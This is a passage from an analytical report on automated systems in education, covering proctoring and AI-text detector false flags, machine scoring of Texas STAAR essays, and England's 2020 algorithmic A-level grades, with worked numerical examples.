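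The university had not yet met its burden of proof. Proctorio had told the university that an outside study found no sign of discrimination, but the study wasn't public and the Institute couldn't examine it. The university had also searched its own log data, but had not sufficiently compared Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence, and the university submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors.

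In October 2023 the Institute accepted the university's defence. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that Pocornie did not have more login problems than other students, and that the Institute attributed hers to an unstable internet connection or her glasses. The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software could well discriminate in another situation.

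*Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, criticises the Institute for considering her case in isolation. The group had analysed the professor's report and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. The criticism is fair with regard to the software, because one student's login record reveals very little about how the software treats other students. But her complaint was about what had happened to her, and a general weakness in face detection doesn't show what caused a particular failure.

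According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Institute also did not blame the university for failing to test the software for discrimination beforehand, because the university had relied on information from Proctorio under the pressure of the pandemic. Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, objects that this excuses a university for making no effort to investigate a product with a known weakness. The excuse is reasonable for the first weeks of a pandemic, but it gets weaker with every exam period.

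The Institute ruled for Pocornie only on the university's handling of her complaint, which people had done without any software. The university took seven months to deal with the complaint, and Ad Valvas reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university's student ombudsman had declined to take the complaint and had not told her where else to go. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises to her and promises to review its complaint procedures, but describes the fault more mildly, as a lack of "sufficient care".

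Proctorio then ended its contract with the university. In *Our Commitment to Our Principles*, Olsen, the company's founder and chief executive, gives the careless handling of the complaint as the reason. The complaint was against the university, so Proctorio never had to answer it, even though the university's first defence relied partly on Proctorio's statements.

### How many flags are wrong

AI-text detectors look for patterns in the writing that are typical of chatbots. They give staff a percentage and some highlighted passages, but no video to review. How much to trust a flag depends on how often the detector is wrong and how many students cheat. The numbers in the following example are invented.

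A university runs 10,000 scripts through a detector, and 500 of them (5 per cent) break its rules on AI. The detector flags 80 per cent of those 500 and 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Scripts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 |

Of the 590 flags, 190 are wrong, or 32 per cent. A member of a misconduct panel who hears that the detector wrongly flags only 2 per cent of honest work may conclude that a flagged student is 98 per cent likely to be guilty, when the figure is really 68 per cent. In general, if b is the share of scripts that involve cheating (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

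f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

With the same detector, 71 per cent of flags are wrong if 1 per cent of students cheat, but fewer than 6 per cent are wrong if 30 per cent cheat. A university therefore can't work out how likely a flag is to be right from the detector's error rates alone. It also needs to know how many of its students cheat, which it doesn't. It can't simply use figures on how many students use AI instead. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which makes one of the most widely used detectors, found some AI use in 53.6 per cent of the Australian work it checked between October 2025 and April 2026. But that figure comes from Turnitin's own software, and some universities allow AI in certain assignments.

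An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between students. People who write in a second language tend to use shorter sentences, a smaller vocabulary and fewer idioms, and detectors associate these patterns with chatbots. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified more than 61 per cent of essays by non-native writers, but almost none by native writers. Other detectors may do better, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

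Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 scripts come from second-language writers, who cheat as often as everyone else. The detector wrongly flags 6 per cent of their honest scripts and 1 per cent of other students'. That makes 114 false flags in the first group and 76 in the second, or 190 in all, so the overall false-flag rate is still 2 per cent. But second-language writers, who are a fifth of the students, receive 60 per cent of the false flags. When the detector flags a second-language writer, it is wrong 59 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for other students.

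Careful review of the 590 flags could separate cheats from honest students. However, a tutor at the University of Melbourne told UMSU, the student union there, that properly checking whether AI wrote an essay takes about two hours, while tutors get paid for 30 minutes per essay. At two hours each, the 590 flags would take 1,180 hours to review. If staff reviewed 11 per cent, the share ProctorU found for exam sessions, they would check 65. If the other flags were dropped, about 356 cheats would keep their marks. If they all led to penalties, about 169 honest students would be penalised without review.

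### The Australian Catholic University

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents in which the Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated" but didn't say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI.

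These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of 6,000 cases were about AI, only 600 were about anything else. Those 600 could make up half of the confirmed breaches only if the university confirmed no more than 1,200 breaches in total. It would have dismissed about 1,500 cases, leaving at least 3,300 neither confirmed nor dismissed. Perhaps many cases ended in a warning, or began as one kind of allegation and ended as another, or perhaps the internal figures really were too high. The student body can't tell which explanation is right because the university hasn't published the numbers needed to check.

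The two sides also disagree about the detector's role. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed cases in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. For example, a paramedic student got a report that highlighted 84 per cent of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

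Some of the harm came before any decision. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. If a flag was enough for the university to withhold her results, the software had already affected her, however carefully a panel later considered the case. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely and said the university regretted the effect on some students.

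The university stopped using the detector in March 2025. ACU's notice to staff, *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), describes this as a pilot. Learning scored 1 in this case because people noticed the problem and changed the procedure, but Bergin reports that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year.

Lecturers now have to refer suspected cases themselves, with supporting evidence. The judgement is theirs again, but they have not been given the time it takes. Leah Kaufmann, an academic at ACU and a vice-president of the lecturers' union, said that "the buck stops with the person out the front of the class", and that staff generally knew little about AI. If a lecturer relies on her own sense of what a chatbot sounds like, the code for processing falls to 1. However, her false-alarm rate might be higher than the software's, and nobody will have measured it.

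### Who has to prove what

ACU asked some students for notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, which Broadley says it no longer does. Students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence. The burden of proof can shift to the student without any change in the rules, because a percentage gives her no reasons to rebut and only she has the drafts that would show how she worked. If she kept no drafts, the flag is the only evidence.

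In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles complaints that students have taken through their university's own procedures without success. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proving misconduct on the university. The note allows universities to use detectors, but staff should understand the software's limits and weigh its report against other evidence. They should show the student everything they rely on, and consider whether their assumptions are unfair to disabled students or those writing in a second language.

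The OIA published six case summaries with the note in July 2025. In one, from *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel gave a student with autism a mark of zero. The same detector had flagged one of the student's earlier essays, and the university had accepted that no AI was involved in that one. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had read the essay and not just the software's report. But the panel had compared the essay with other work that the student never got a chance to discuss, and had not properly considered the student's planning notes. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The panel's original decision was unfair even though processing was a 3.

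Another student had to attend a viva, an oral examination, after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The panel concluded that the student had not shown that the work was their own, when the university should have had to show that it was not. OIA upheld the complaint because the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and had asked about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment. In a third case, a student said in a viva that they had used Google to find synonyms, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. OIA accepted a separate finding of collusion, but it also found that the university had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

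A fourth student's essay cited sources that didn't exist, which is stronger evidence than a detector's percentage score. The student blamed muddled notes and supplied earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it found this unconvincing, and the university agreed to reconsider.

The remaining two complaints failed. In one, a student had admitted in a viva to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it, and OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence. In the other, an MBA student had run a marker's feedback through a detector and complained that AI had written part of it. The university replied that the marker had used a standard template. Predictable phrases from a template can look like AI writing, as can a cautious student's prose.

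The OIA expects universities to decide on the balance of probability, which means deciding whether misconduct is more likely than not. In the invented example, a flag alone would meet that standard, since 68 per cent of flagged students had cheated, but a university that punished every flagged student would punish 190 honest ones. A flag alone would not meet the standard for second-language writers, because only 41 per cent of those flagged had cheated. Asking for drafts and holding a viva can separate honest students from those who cheated, provided that the university doesn't find a student guilty just for having no drafts.

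The summaries can't show how often universities get this wrong, because students who receive a light penalty may never complain, and the OIA says it receives few such complaints. Some cases go wrong before any hearing. Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* describes a student who learned by email that her markers had given her zero. A lawyer had to point out that the university had not let her defend herself.

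Court cases about proctoring have mostly concerned whether a university may watch its students this way at all. Ad Valvas reports that in 2021 an appeal court let the University of Amsterdam use proctoring. Privacy International's *Studying under Surveillance* describes two cases that went the other way. A French court provisionally suspended a program called TestWe, and a US federal court held that Cleveland State University's scan of a student's room was an unreasonable search. A student who wins such a case may avoid the software, but the ruling won't help another student who has to explain a flag.

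### The case for using flags only as leads

Universities have good reasons to want a warning of possible cheating. A degree is worth less to honest students if others can get one by cheating, and staff can't investigate 10,000 scripts. If staff use a flag only to decide where to look, a false one should lead to little more than a conversation with the student. Turnitin warns that its AI report should not be the sole basis for action against a student. In the invented example, a flagged script is far more likely to involve cheating than one picked at random (68 per cent against 5), so looking at flagged scripts first saves a lot of time.

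This argument is sound when the detector has known error rates and staff have time to follow up. It is weaker for Proctorio as the Twente researchers tested it, because the software led staff to almost none of the students who cheated. The argument also assumes that reviewers form their own view, but a person who already knows the score may look for evidence that fits it. The same problem arises when graders see a machine's score before giving their own.

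ProctorU's experience suggests that lack of time is the main weakness of human review. *AI-only proctoring risky and doesn't work*, an article by the company in Times Higher Education, argues that institutions often don't check the flags they are responsible for reviewing. As with dropout alerts, the staff shortage that led institutions to buy the software also limits how well they can review its flags. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026. Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using detectors as the main evidence of misconduct until someone has independently validated them, and to rely more on oral defences and work submitted in stages. He concedes that these take more staff time per student.

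A university that keeps its detector can at least make the review hard to skip. It could leave marks and transcripts unchanged until a named person has recorded what evidence there is besides the detector's score. It could also hold short oral exams with some students the software didn't flag, so that being invited to one wouldn't imply an accusation and staff would learn how much cheating the detector misses. It could also count how many flags staff open. ProctorU discovered this way that its customers were ignoring most flags.

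## Machine scoring of state test essays in Texas

In Texas, software first marks every answer that pupils write in English on the state's standardised tests, and people re-mark a little over a quarter of them. For the rest, the state reports the software's mark as the result, whereas a cheating flag is supposed to start an inquiry.

A 2023 redesign of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) added an essay to the reading test for every grade, and The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the tests now have six to seven times as many questions requiring written answers. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, estimated that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The agency introduced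 machine scoring with the December 2023 tests. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

### From an essay to a mark

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the system worked on the reading and language arts tests of April 2024. Cambium Assessment, the company that supplies the scoring engine, did this evaluation under the agency's direction, so it was judging its own product. For an essay question, the process runs as follows:

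1. People mark a sample. Pupils answer the new question in a field test that doesn't affect their results, and about 3,000 answers go through two rounds of human scoring. Texas educators also choose "anchor" answers that show what each mark looks like, as Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains.
2. Cambium trains the engine to reproduce those marks. The engine measures features such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and paragraphing, along with features connected to meaning. Cambium keeps back 15 per cent of the marked answers to test the result.
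3. The engine marks every essay. One statistical model imitates the first human reader and another imitates the second. Each can give up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). The engine combines the two models' results, so the maximum is 10.
4. A further model produces a confidence value, which estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a human scorer's. It learned this from the held-back answers, where Cambium could see which of the engine's marks had matched.
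5. The system sends some essays to people: a random tenth, those with certain oddities, and those whose confidence value is in the lowest tenth. Two people read each essay, and an expert settles any gap of more than one point. The human mark replaces the engine's.
6. Cambium retrains the engine on some of the new human marks and runs it again on every answer. This can send more answers to people.

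In spring 2024 the engine marked 9.69 million answers, including short ones of a sentence or two. Its mark was final for 71.8 per cent of them. Human scorers received about 16 per cent because the engine's confidence was low, nearly 10 per cent through random selection, and about 2 per cent because the answers were unusual. The low-confidence share was above a tenth because the original engine and the retrained one each flagged the tenth of answers with its lowest confidence scores. Human scorers marked all answers written for the Spanish-language version of STAAR.

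The 2024 evaluation lists six kinds of essay that score zero under fixed rules, without anyone reading them. They include essays of eight words or fewer and those that copy at least 80 per cent of their text from the passage or the question. The agency's 2023 description, however, says that unusual answers, including very short or copied ones, go to human scorers. The fixed rules gave a zero to about one essay in ten, and to nearly one in six in third grade. Most of these essays probably deserved a zero, but a child who quotes the passage at length and adds a good paragraph of her own could also get one under the 80 per cent rule.

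A reasonable code for the whole system is [4,3,3,2].

| Task | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 4 | The test platform records what pupils type |
| Processing | 3 | The engine marks every answer; people re-mark some and monitor the engine's results daily |
| Acting | 3 | Results go out to districts from the scoring system; people can replace a mark on request |
| Learning | 2 | People supply new marks and set the rules; software refits its formulas to those marks |

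The 3 for processing describes the system as a whole, in which people supervise the engine's performance across thousands of answers, better than it describes the scoring of any one pupil's essay. If her essay goes to human scorers, they mark it without seeing the engine's result, which amounts to a 1. If it doesn't, the engine's mark stands without anyone checking it, which is a 4.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

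That supervision relies heavily on a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two scorers. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The formula is

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got i from the person and j from the engine, and Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the two sets of marks were unrelated. To find Eᵢⱼ, multiply the row total by the column total and divide by the number of answers.

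Suppose a person and an engine each mark 100 short answers out of 2 (the numbers are invented):

| | Engine: 0 | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Person: 1 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Person: 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

They disagree by one point on 20 answers, so the top sum is 20. If their marks were unrelated, we would expect 48 gaps of one point and 18 gaps of two, so the bottom sum is 48 + 18 × 4, or 120. Kappa is 1 − 20/120, or about 0.83.

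Cambium required a kappa of at least 0.7 for essays. For short answers, the engine's agreement with people could be no more than 0.10 below people's agreement with each other. Cambium also checked how often the engine's marks matched people's exactly and whether they were higher or lower on average.

In the random sample, the engine passed every test. On short answers its average kappa with the human mark was 0.86, compared with 0.82 between two people. On essays its kappa ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Cambium repeated the tests separately for boys and girls, Black, Latino and White pupils, poorer pupils and English learners. The engine failed only on one short question for boys and one for English learners. This is much better evidence of equal treatment than most universities have about their AI-text detectors.

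The random sample makes the engine look slightly better than it is, because it includes the answers Cambium used to retrain the engine. Those answers made up as much as 29 per cent of the sample for short answers and 17 per cent for essays. But the sample also includes hundreds of thousands of other answers, so this overlap can't explain the result.

### What a good average can hide

Very different kinds of mistake can produce a kappa of 0.83. In the example, the engine could instead have misscored only eight answers, four by one point and four by two. With the same totals, the top sum would again be 20 and kappa again 0.83, but four pupils would have received zero instead of full marks, or full marks instead of zero.

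The measure is also insensitive to rare failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are unusual, such as an argument written as a dialogue, and the rest are like those in the table. If the person gives all 100 full marks and the engine gives them zero, kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.80. That is still well above 0.7, even though the engine has completely misscored one pupil in a hundred.

On the sixth-grade essay in Texas, the engine and human readers agreed closely overall on the mark for ideas (kappa 0.88), but they gave exactly the same mark out of 6 on only 52 per cent of essays and differed by two points or more on 13 per cent. Each of the engine's models matched a single reader about as often as two readers matched each other. Even so, high overall agreement does not help a pupil whose mark is three points too low.

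Sending low-confidence answers to people is meant to catch such cases, and it catches some. On low-confidence short answers, the engine matched the human mark 72 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent in the random sample. Two human markers also agreed less often on these answers, so many were probably hard to mark.

The evaluation's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the engine differed from people on answers the confidence rule didn't flag, a rate the evaluation doesn't report. The engine and people disagreed on about 13 per cent of short answers overall, and on about 28 per cent of the low-confidence ones. Outside the random sample, about 19 per cent of short answers had low confidence. Low-confidence answers therefore account for about 5 of the 13 percentage points. The other 8 come from unflagged answers, so a person would have given a different mark to 9 or 10 per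 cent of those. That is more than 400,000 answers, and more than half of all the disagreements.

These disagreements are not necessarily errors, since two people marking the same short answers also differed about 15 per cent of the time. But an expert can settle a visible disagreement between two people, whereas if no person reads an answer, nobody finds out when the engine's score differs from the one a person would have given. For essays, the engine's two models are a weaker check on each other than two readers would be, because both were trained on the same answers and may make the same mistakes.

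The confidence rule misses some errors because it estimates confidence from patterns in the engine's own output. If the two models both strongly indicate a zero for a kind of essay that was rare in their training data, the confidence value can be high even though the score is wrong. Texas separately checks for answers full of unfamiliar words, but a strange argument can use ordinary words. Retraining may not help much either, because in 2024 it mainly used answers on which two human scorers had agreed, and these are likely to be more clear-cut.

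The confidence value also only ranks answers against one another. The rule flags the lowest tenth however well the engine is scoring, so a fault that affected half the answers would not by itself send more of them to people. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, cautions more generally in *Principles of AI use in marking* that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their real accuracy.

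### The rise in zeros

Complaints began with the December 2023 results. The superintendent in Lewisville, near Dallas, described a "drastic increase" in written answers that scored zero, The Verge reported. A state legislator, Gina Hinojosa, complained that the agency had brought in the system without notice. The agency replied that it had told her committee of the plan in August 2022, according to The Dallas Express.

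The Texas Education Agency attributed the lower marks to the test's redesign. In a presentation on scoring, it pointed out that new essay questions and marking criteria were introduced in spring 2023, only months before machine scoring began that December. A comparison of December 2023 with December 2022 therefore reflects both changes. The new criteria are strict. An essay with a clear main idea can still get zero for ideas if it is badly organised and hardly develops the point, and a zero for ideas brings an automatic zero for conventions.

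The spring 2024 random sample allows the fairest test, which is to compare human and engine scores on the same essays. On all eight essay questions, people gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did. In fifth grade, people gave it to 47 per cent of essays and the engine to 38 per cent. In the ninth-grade course, the figures were 32 and 28 per cent. Harsher scoring by the engine is therefore unlikely to have caused the zeros, at least by that spring.

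The comparison supports the agency, but it excludes the essays that scored zero by fixed rule and comes from a later test with a retrained engine. The agency did offer districts more information on certain December essays, which they could use to answer questions from schools and parents. Publishing how many of December's zeros came from each rule would have answered the complaint more directly.

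### Who can ask for a second reading

A parent who doubts a mark can't appeal to the state directly. She has to persuade the school district, whose testing staff can request a rescore by a person within a set period. The district pays a fee for each request, but the state waives it if the mark changes.

Dallas's school district asked for rescores of thousands of tests, and about a third went up. This may not be strong evidence against the engine. In the spring 2024 sample, the engine and human marks for ideas differed on 46 per cent of essays, with neither consistently higher. If Dallas had sent in machine-marked essays at random, nearly a quarter would have gained points for ideas alone. The district also had every reason to choose answers it thought had been scored too low, and if it did, a third is a fairly modest share.

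The more worrying implication is that many essay marks depend on who or what does the marking. A pupil just below the pass mark may pass on a second reading, but only if her district is willing to risk the fee. In Bovens's terms, the district is the forum that can make the state reconsider, and under the rule it may have to pay to do so.

Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and gave expert evidence for the state in a lawsuit over STAAR, says the engine's scoring is nothing like pasting answers into ChatGPT and asking for a score. The testing described above supports his claim. But agreement statistics don't explain why a child got a particular mark, which is what a parent wants to know.

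### A teacher in Massachusetts finds the fault

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025, when a technical fault led an AI system to mis-score about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's MCAS tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state's education department said the fault affected one or two pupils' scores in each of 145 districts. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average nearly ten per district.

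A summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* says that a teacher in Lowell noticed odd marks before the contractor, Cognia, found the fault. This was in mid-July, when Massachusetts had sent schools preliminary results and was inviting corrections. An educator in Lowell re-marked three essays and found one score off by one point, another off by two, and a third essay that had scored 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. Cognia then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and the problem was resolved by early August.

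Routine monitoring could easily miss a fault of this size. If Massachusetts had checked a random tenth of its essays, as Texas does, about 140 of the 75,000 essays in the sample would have been affected. The rate of exact agreement between machine and human scores would have dropped by at most 0.2 percentage points. To find the fault, someone would have had to look at the essays with the largest gaps between the two scores, such as a 0 and a 6.

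The teacher had advantages that the monitoring lacked. She could see the essays next to their marks, and a teacher usually knows what her pupils can do. The state had also set aside time for objections before the results became final. But this safeguard mainly catches scores that are too low, because teachers look closely at a good writer's zero but have little reason to report a weak writer's 6. It also depends on a teacher checking, and the people who found the error were not responsible for preventing it.

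### England's rule on AI as sole marker

In Texas, a machine alone settles most marks, which England does not allow. In September 2023 the regulator, Ofqual, told every awarding organisation (the bodies that set and mark qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) says that its rules require a human judgement in marking, and that AI might introduce bias, mistakes and marks that nobody can explain. The requirement rests on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

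The rule still stands. Ofqual (2026) restated it in January, calling AI promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs the same month that AI still makes mistakes and that its marks are hard to challenge. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 but said its approach remained the same, in a notice carried by BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

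Under such a rule, Texas could keep its engine, but a person would have to judge the 71.8 per cent of answers that no person now judges. Good average agreement wouldn't be enough, because the requirement applies to individual marking decisions, not the system's overall record. The requirement applies less clearly to Texas's fixed zeros, because Ofqual doesn't count computer marking as AI if experts have set the criteria and the system can't adapt beyond them. A fixed zero for eight-word essays might therefore fall outside the ban on AI, but it would still have to meet Ofqual's other rules.

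Following the English position would cost more. If Texas's entire estimate of $15 million to $20 million were spent on the roughly 7 million answers that only the engine marked that spring, human scoring would cost two to three dollars an answer. That doesn't seem much for a mark that can affect a pupil's future, although the state would also have to find and train the scorers. Human scorers are also inconsistent, and the Texas figures give no reason to think that a single hurried reader would mark ordinary answers more accurately than the engine. The case for a human scorer is strongest for unusual answers and for pupils who want someone to explain their mark.

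### Scorers who see the machine's mark first

Requiring a human judgement also doesn't settle how independent that judgement must be. Automation bias can affect an examiner who sees a machine's score of "2 out of 6" before reading an essay, just as it can affect a misconduct reviewer who already knows a detector's score. England prefers to use AI to check marks that people have already given, which avoids this bias at the first reading. The bias could return if a senior examiner sees the machine's mark while deciding whether to change a colleague's.

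Texas avoids it by withholding the engine's mark from human scorers. To measure how much difference this makes, an experimenter could give the same essays to two groups of graders at random and show the machine's mark only to one group. Some of those marks should be deliberately wrong, since a grader who agrees with a correct mark may simply be right. If U is the average mark from graders who work unaided, A the average from those who see the machine's mark, and M the mark they see, the pull is

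(A − U) / (M − U).

For example, if an essay averages 4 from graders who don't see the machine's score and 3.1 from graders who see that the machine gave it a 1, seeing the score has moved the average 30 per cent of the way towards the machine's.

A pull of that size would also distort the monitoring. If every human mark moved 30 per cent of the way towards the engine's, the gaps between them would shrink to 70 per cent of their original size, and the squared gaps to about half. A kappa of 0.80 would rise to about 0.90 without any improvement in the engine. A testing agency that let its scorers see the machine's marks could therefore report better agreement even though its human check had become weaker.

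## The grades calculated for English students in 2020

In 2020, Ofqual designed a system that awarded A-level grades to students who had sat no exam, well before it barred AI from being the sole marker of a student's work. A levels are the main qualifications for university entry in England, and most students take three at 18. On 18 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The exam boards instead calculated 718,276 A-level grades, mostly from teachers' rankings and schools' past results. They issued the grades on 13 August, and the government dropped them four days later.

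### What teachers sent in

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report from August 2020, sets out the method. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards every student's predicted grade, meaning the grade the student would most likely have got if the exams had gone ahead, and the student's place in a rank order of the school's students in that subject. At least two teachers had to sign off these judgements, and the head had to declare them correct. Schools were not allowed to reveal them to students or parents, so that teachers could judge without pressure.

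Ofqual wanted the ranks because teachers are better at putting students in order than at predicting their grades. In the studies it reviewed, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, but recent studies still found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between predictions and results. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every student still puts them in the right order.

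On 31 March Williamson directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual decided that a school's past results should usually count for more than its teachers' predictions. In its public consultation, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of the model, but only 54 per cent supported giving more weight to the statistics.

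### The formula

The model predicted how many students at each school should get each grade in each subject, and then handed out those grades in rank order. It started from the school's results over the previous three years and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in their GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16. The prediction was

Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)cₖⱼ + rⱼ(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ),

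which simplifies to

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ).

The symbols mean the following:

- j is the school and k is the grade.
- Pₖⱼ is the predicted share of this year's students at school j who get grade k or better in the subject.
- cₖⱼ is the share of the school's past students who got grade k or better.
- pₖⱼ is the share of those past students who would have got grade k or better if they had done as well as students across the country with similar GCSE results.
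- qₖⱼ is the same estimate for this year's students.
- rⱼ is the share of students whose GCSE records the boards could find. They worked it out separately for past and present students and used the lower figure.

The difference between q and p therefore measures how much stronger or weaker this year's group is. To estimate p and q, the boards sorted students into ten bands by GCSE results and looked up how each band had done nationally. In the report's example subject, 78.6 per cent of past students in the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7 per cent of those in the fifth.

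### A class of ten

Suppose Priya is one of ten students taking A-level history at her school (the numbers are invented). Of the 40 students who took it there over the past three years, none got an A* (the highest grade), four got an A and three got a U (a fail). This year's group has slightly better GCSEs. The boards can find GCSE records for 38 of the 40 past students and nine of the ten current ones, so r is 0.9. The predicted share of A grades is 10 + 0.9 × (17 − 12), or 14.5 per cent.

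| Grade or better | c: past results (%) | p: national pattern, past students (%) | q: national pattern, this year (%) | P: prediction (%) | Ranks that get exactly this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | None |
| A | 10 | 12 | 17 | 14.5 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 34 | 40 | 35.4 | 2 to 4 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 68 | 65.4 | 5 to 7 |
| D | 82.5 | 86 | 90 | 86.1 | 8 and 9 |
| E | 92.5 | 96 | 97 | 93.4 | None |
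| U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In a class of ten, 14.5 per cent is 1.45 students, which rounds to one, so only the top-ranked student gets an A. Priya is second and gets a B. Her teacher had predicted, in rank order, A*, A, B, B, B, C, C, D, D and E. The model produces A, B, B, B, C, C, C, D, D and U. Four of the ten students drop a grade, including the last, whose teacher expected him to pass. He fails because 93.4 per cent of ten students rounds to nine passes.

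The teacher's prediction affects Priya's grade only by helping to place her second. If he had predicted an A* for her and left the order alone, she would still have got a B. Her own GCSEs matter only as part of the class's record. But if a quarter of the school's past students had got an A, the predicted share of As would have been 29.5 per cent, enough for three As, including one for her.

One more step could have changed this. The boards placed every student on a national scale with 100 points for each grade, then moved the grade boundaries to bring the country's results into line with expectations. Priya would have been about 98 points into grade B, so even a small downward shift in the A boundary would have given her an A. Senior examiners normally look at students' work before they settle the boundaries, but in 2020 they had none to look at.

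The model also did not account for whether a school was improving. Ofqual had found that only 0.8 per cent of schools beat the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016, so it considered trends too unreliable to project. This was sensible for most schools, but it meant that a school with an excellent new history teacher had its grades tied to results achieved under the previous teacher.

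### The exception for small classes

The model couldn't predict reliably for very small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades there. It measured size by combining the number of students this year with the number in the past data:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂),

where n₁ is this year's entry and n₂ the past entry. If H was below 5, students got the grades their teachers had predicted. Above 15, only the model counted. In between, the boards mixed the two, with a weight of (15 − H)/10 on the teachers' grades.

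Priya's class, with 10 current students and 40 past students, has an H of 16, just large enough for the model to apply in full. A class with six current students and 24 past students has an H of 9.6, which puts 54 per cent of the weight on the teacher's grades. With three current students and 12 past students, H is 4.8, low enough that Priya would have got the A her teacher predicted.

Since teachers' predictions were generally optimistic, this exception helped students in subjects that few people take. About 70 per cent of the schools and colleges offering German had groups small enough to get teachers' grades outright, compared with 9 per cent for mathematics. Among students whose GCSE records the boards could match, the share who got an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the statistical prediction in German and 0.4 points above it in mathematics.

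Ofqual had expected some of this. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady, but rejected the idea because those students would have been marked down to offset other students' generous grades. Blake Morgan's *Big data and algorithms lessons from class of 2020*, a law firm's commentary, argues that smaller classes appeared to benefit "at the expense of larger centres". The exception didn't lower Priya's grades, so that isn't quite right about grades, but she was competing for university places with students who had kept their teachers' predictions.

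### Whose grades fell

The boards lowered 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, or about 280,000, and raised about 2 per cent. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of results were within one grade of the teacher's prediction, but a one-grade reduction could still make a student miss a university offer that required an A.

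The share of grades at A or above rose at every type of school compared with 2019.

| Type of school or college | 2019 (%) | 2020 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | 2.0 |
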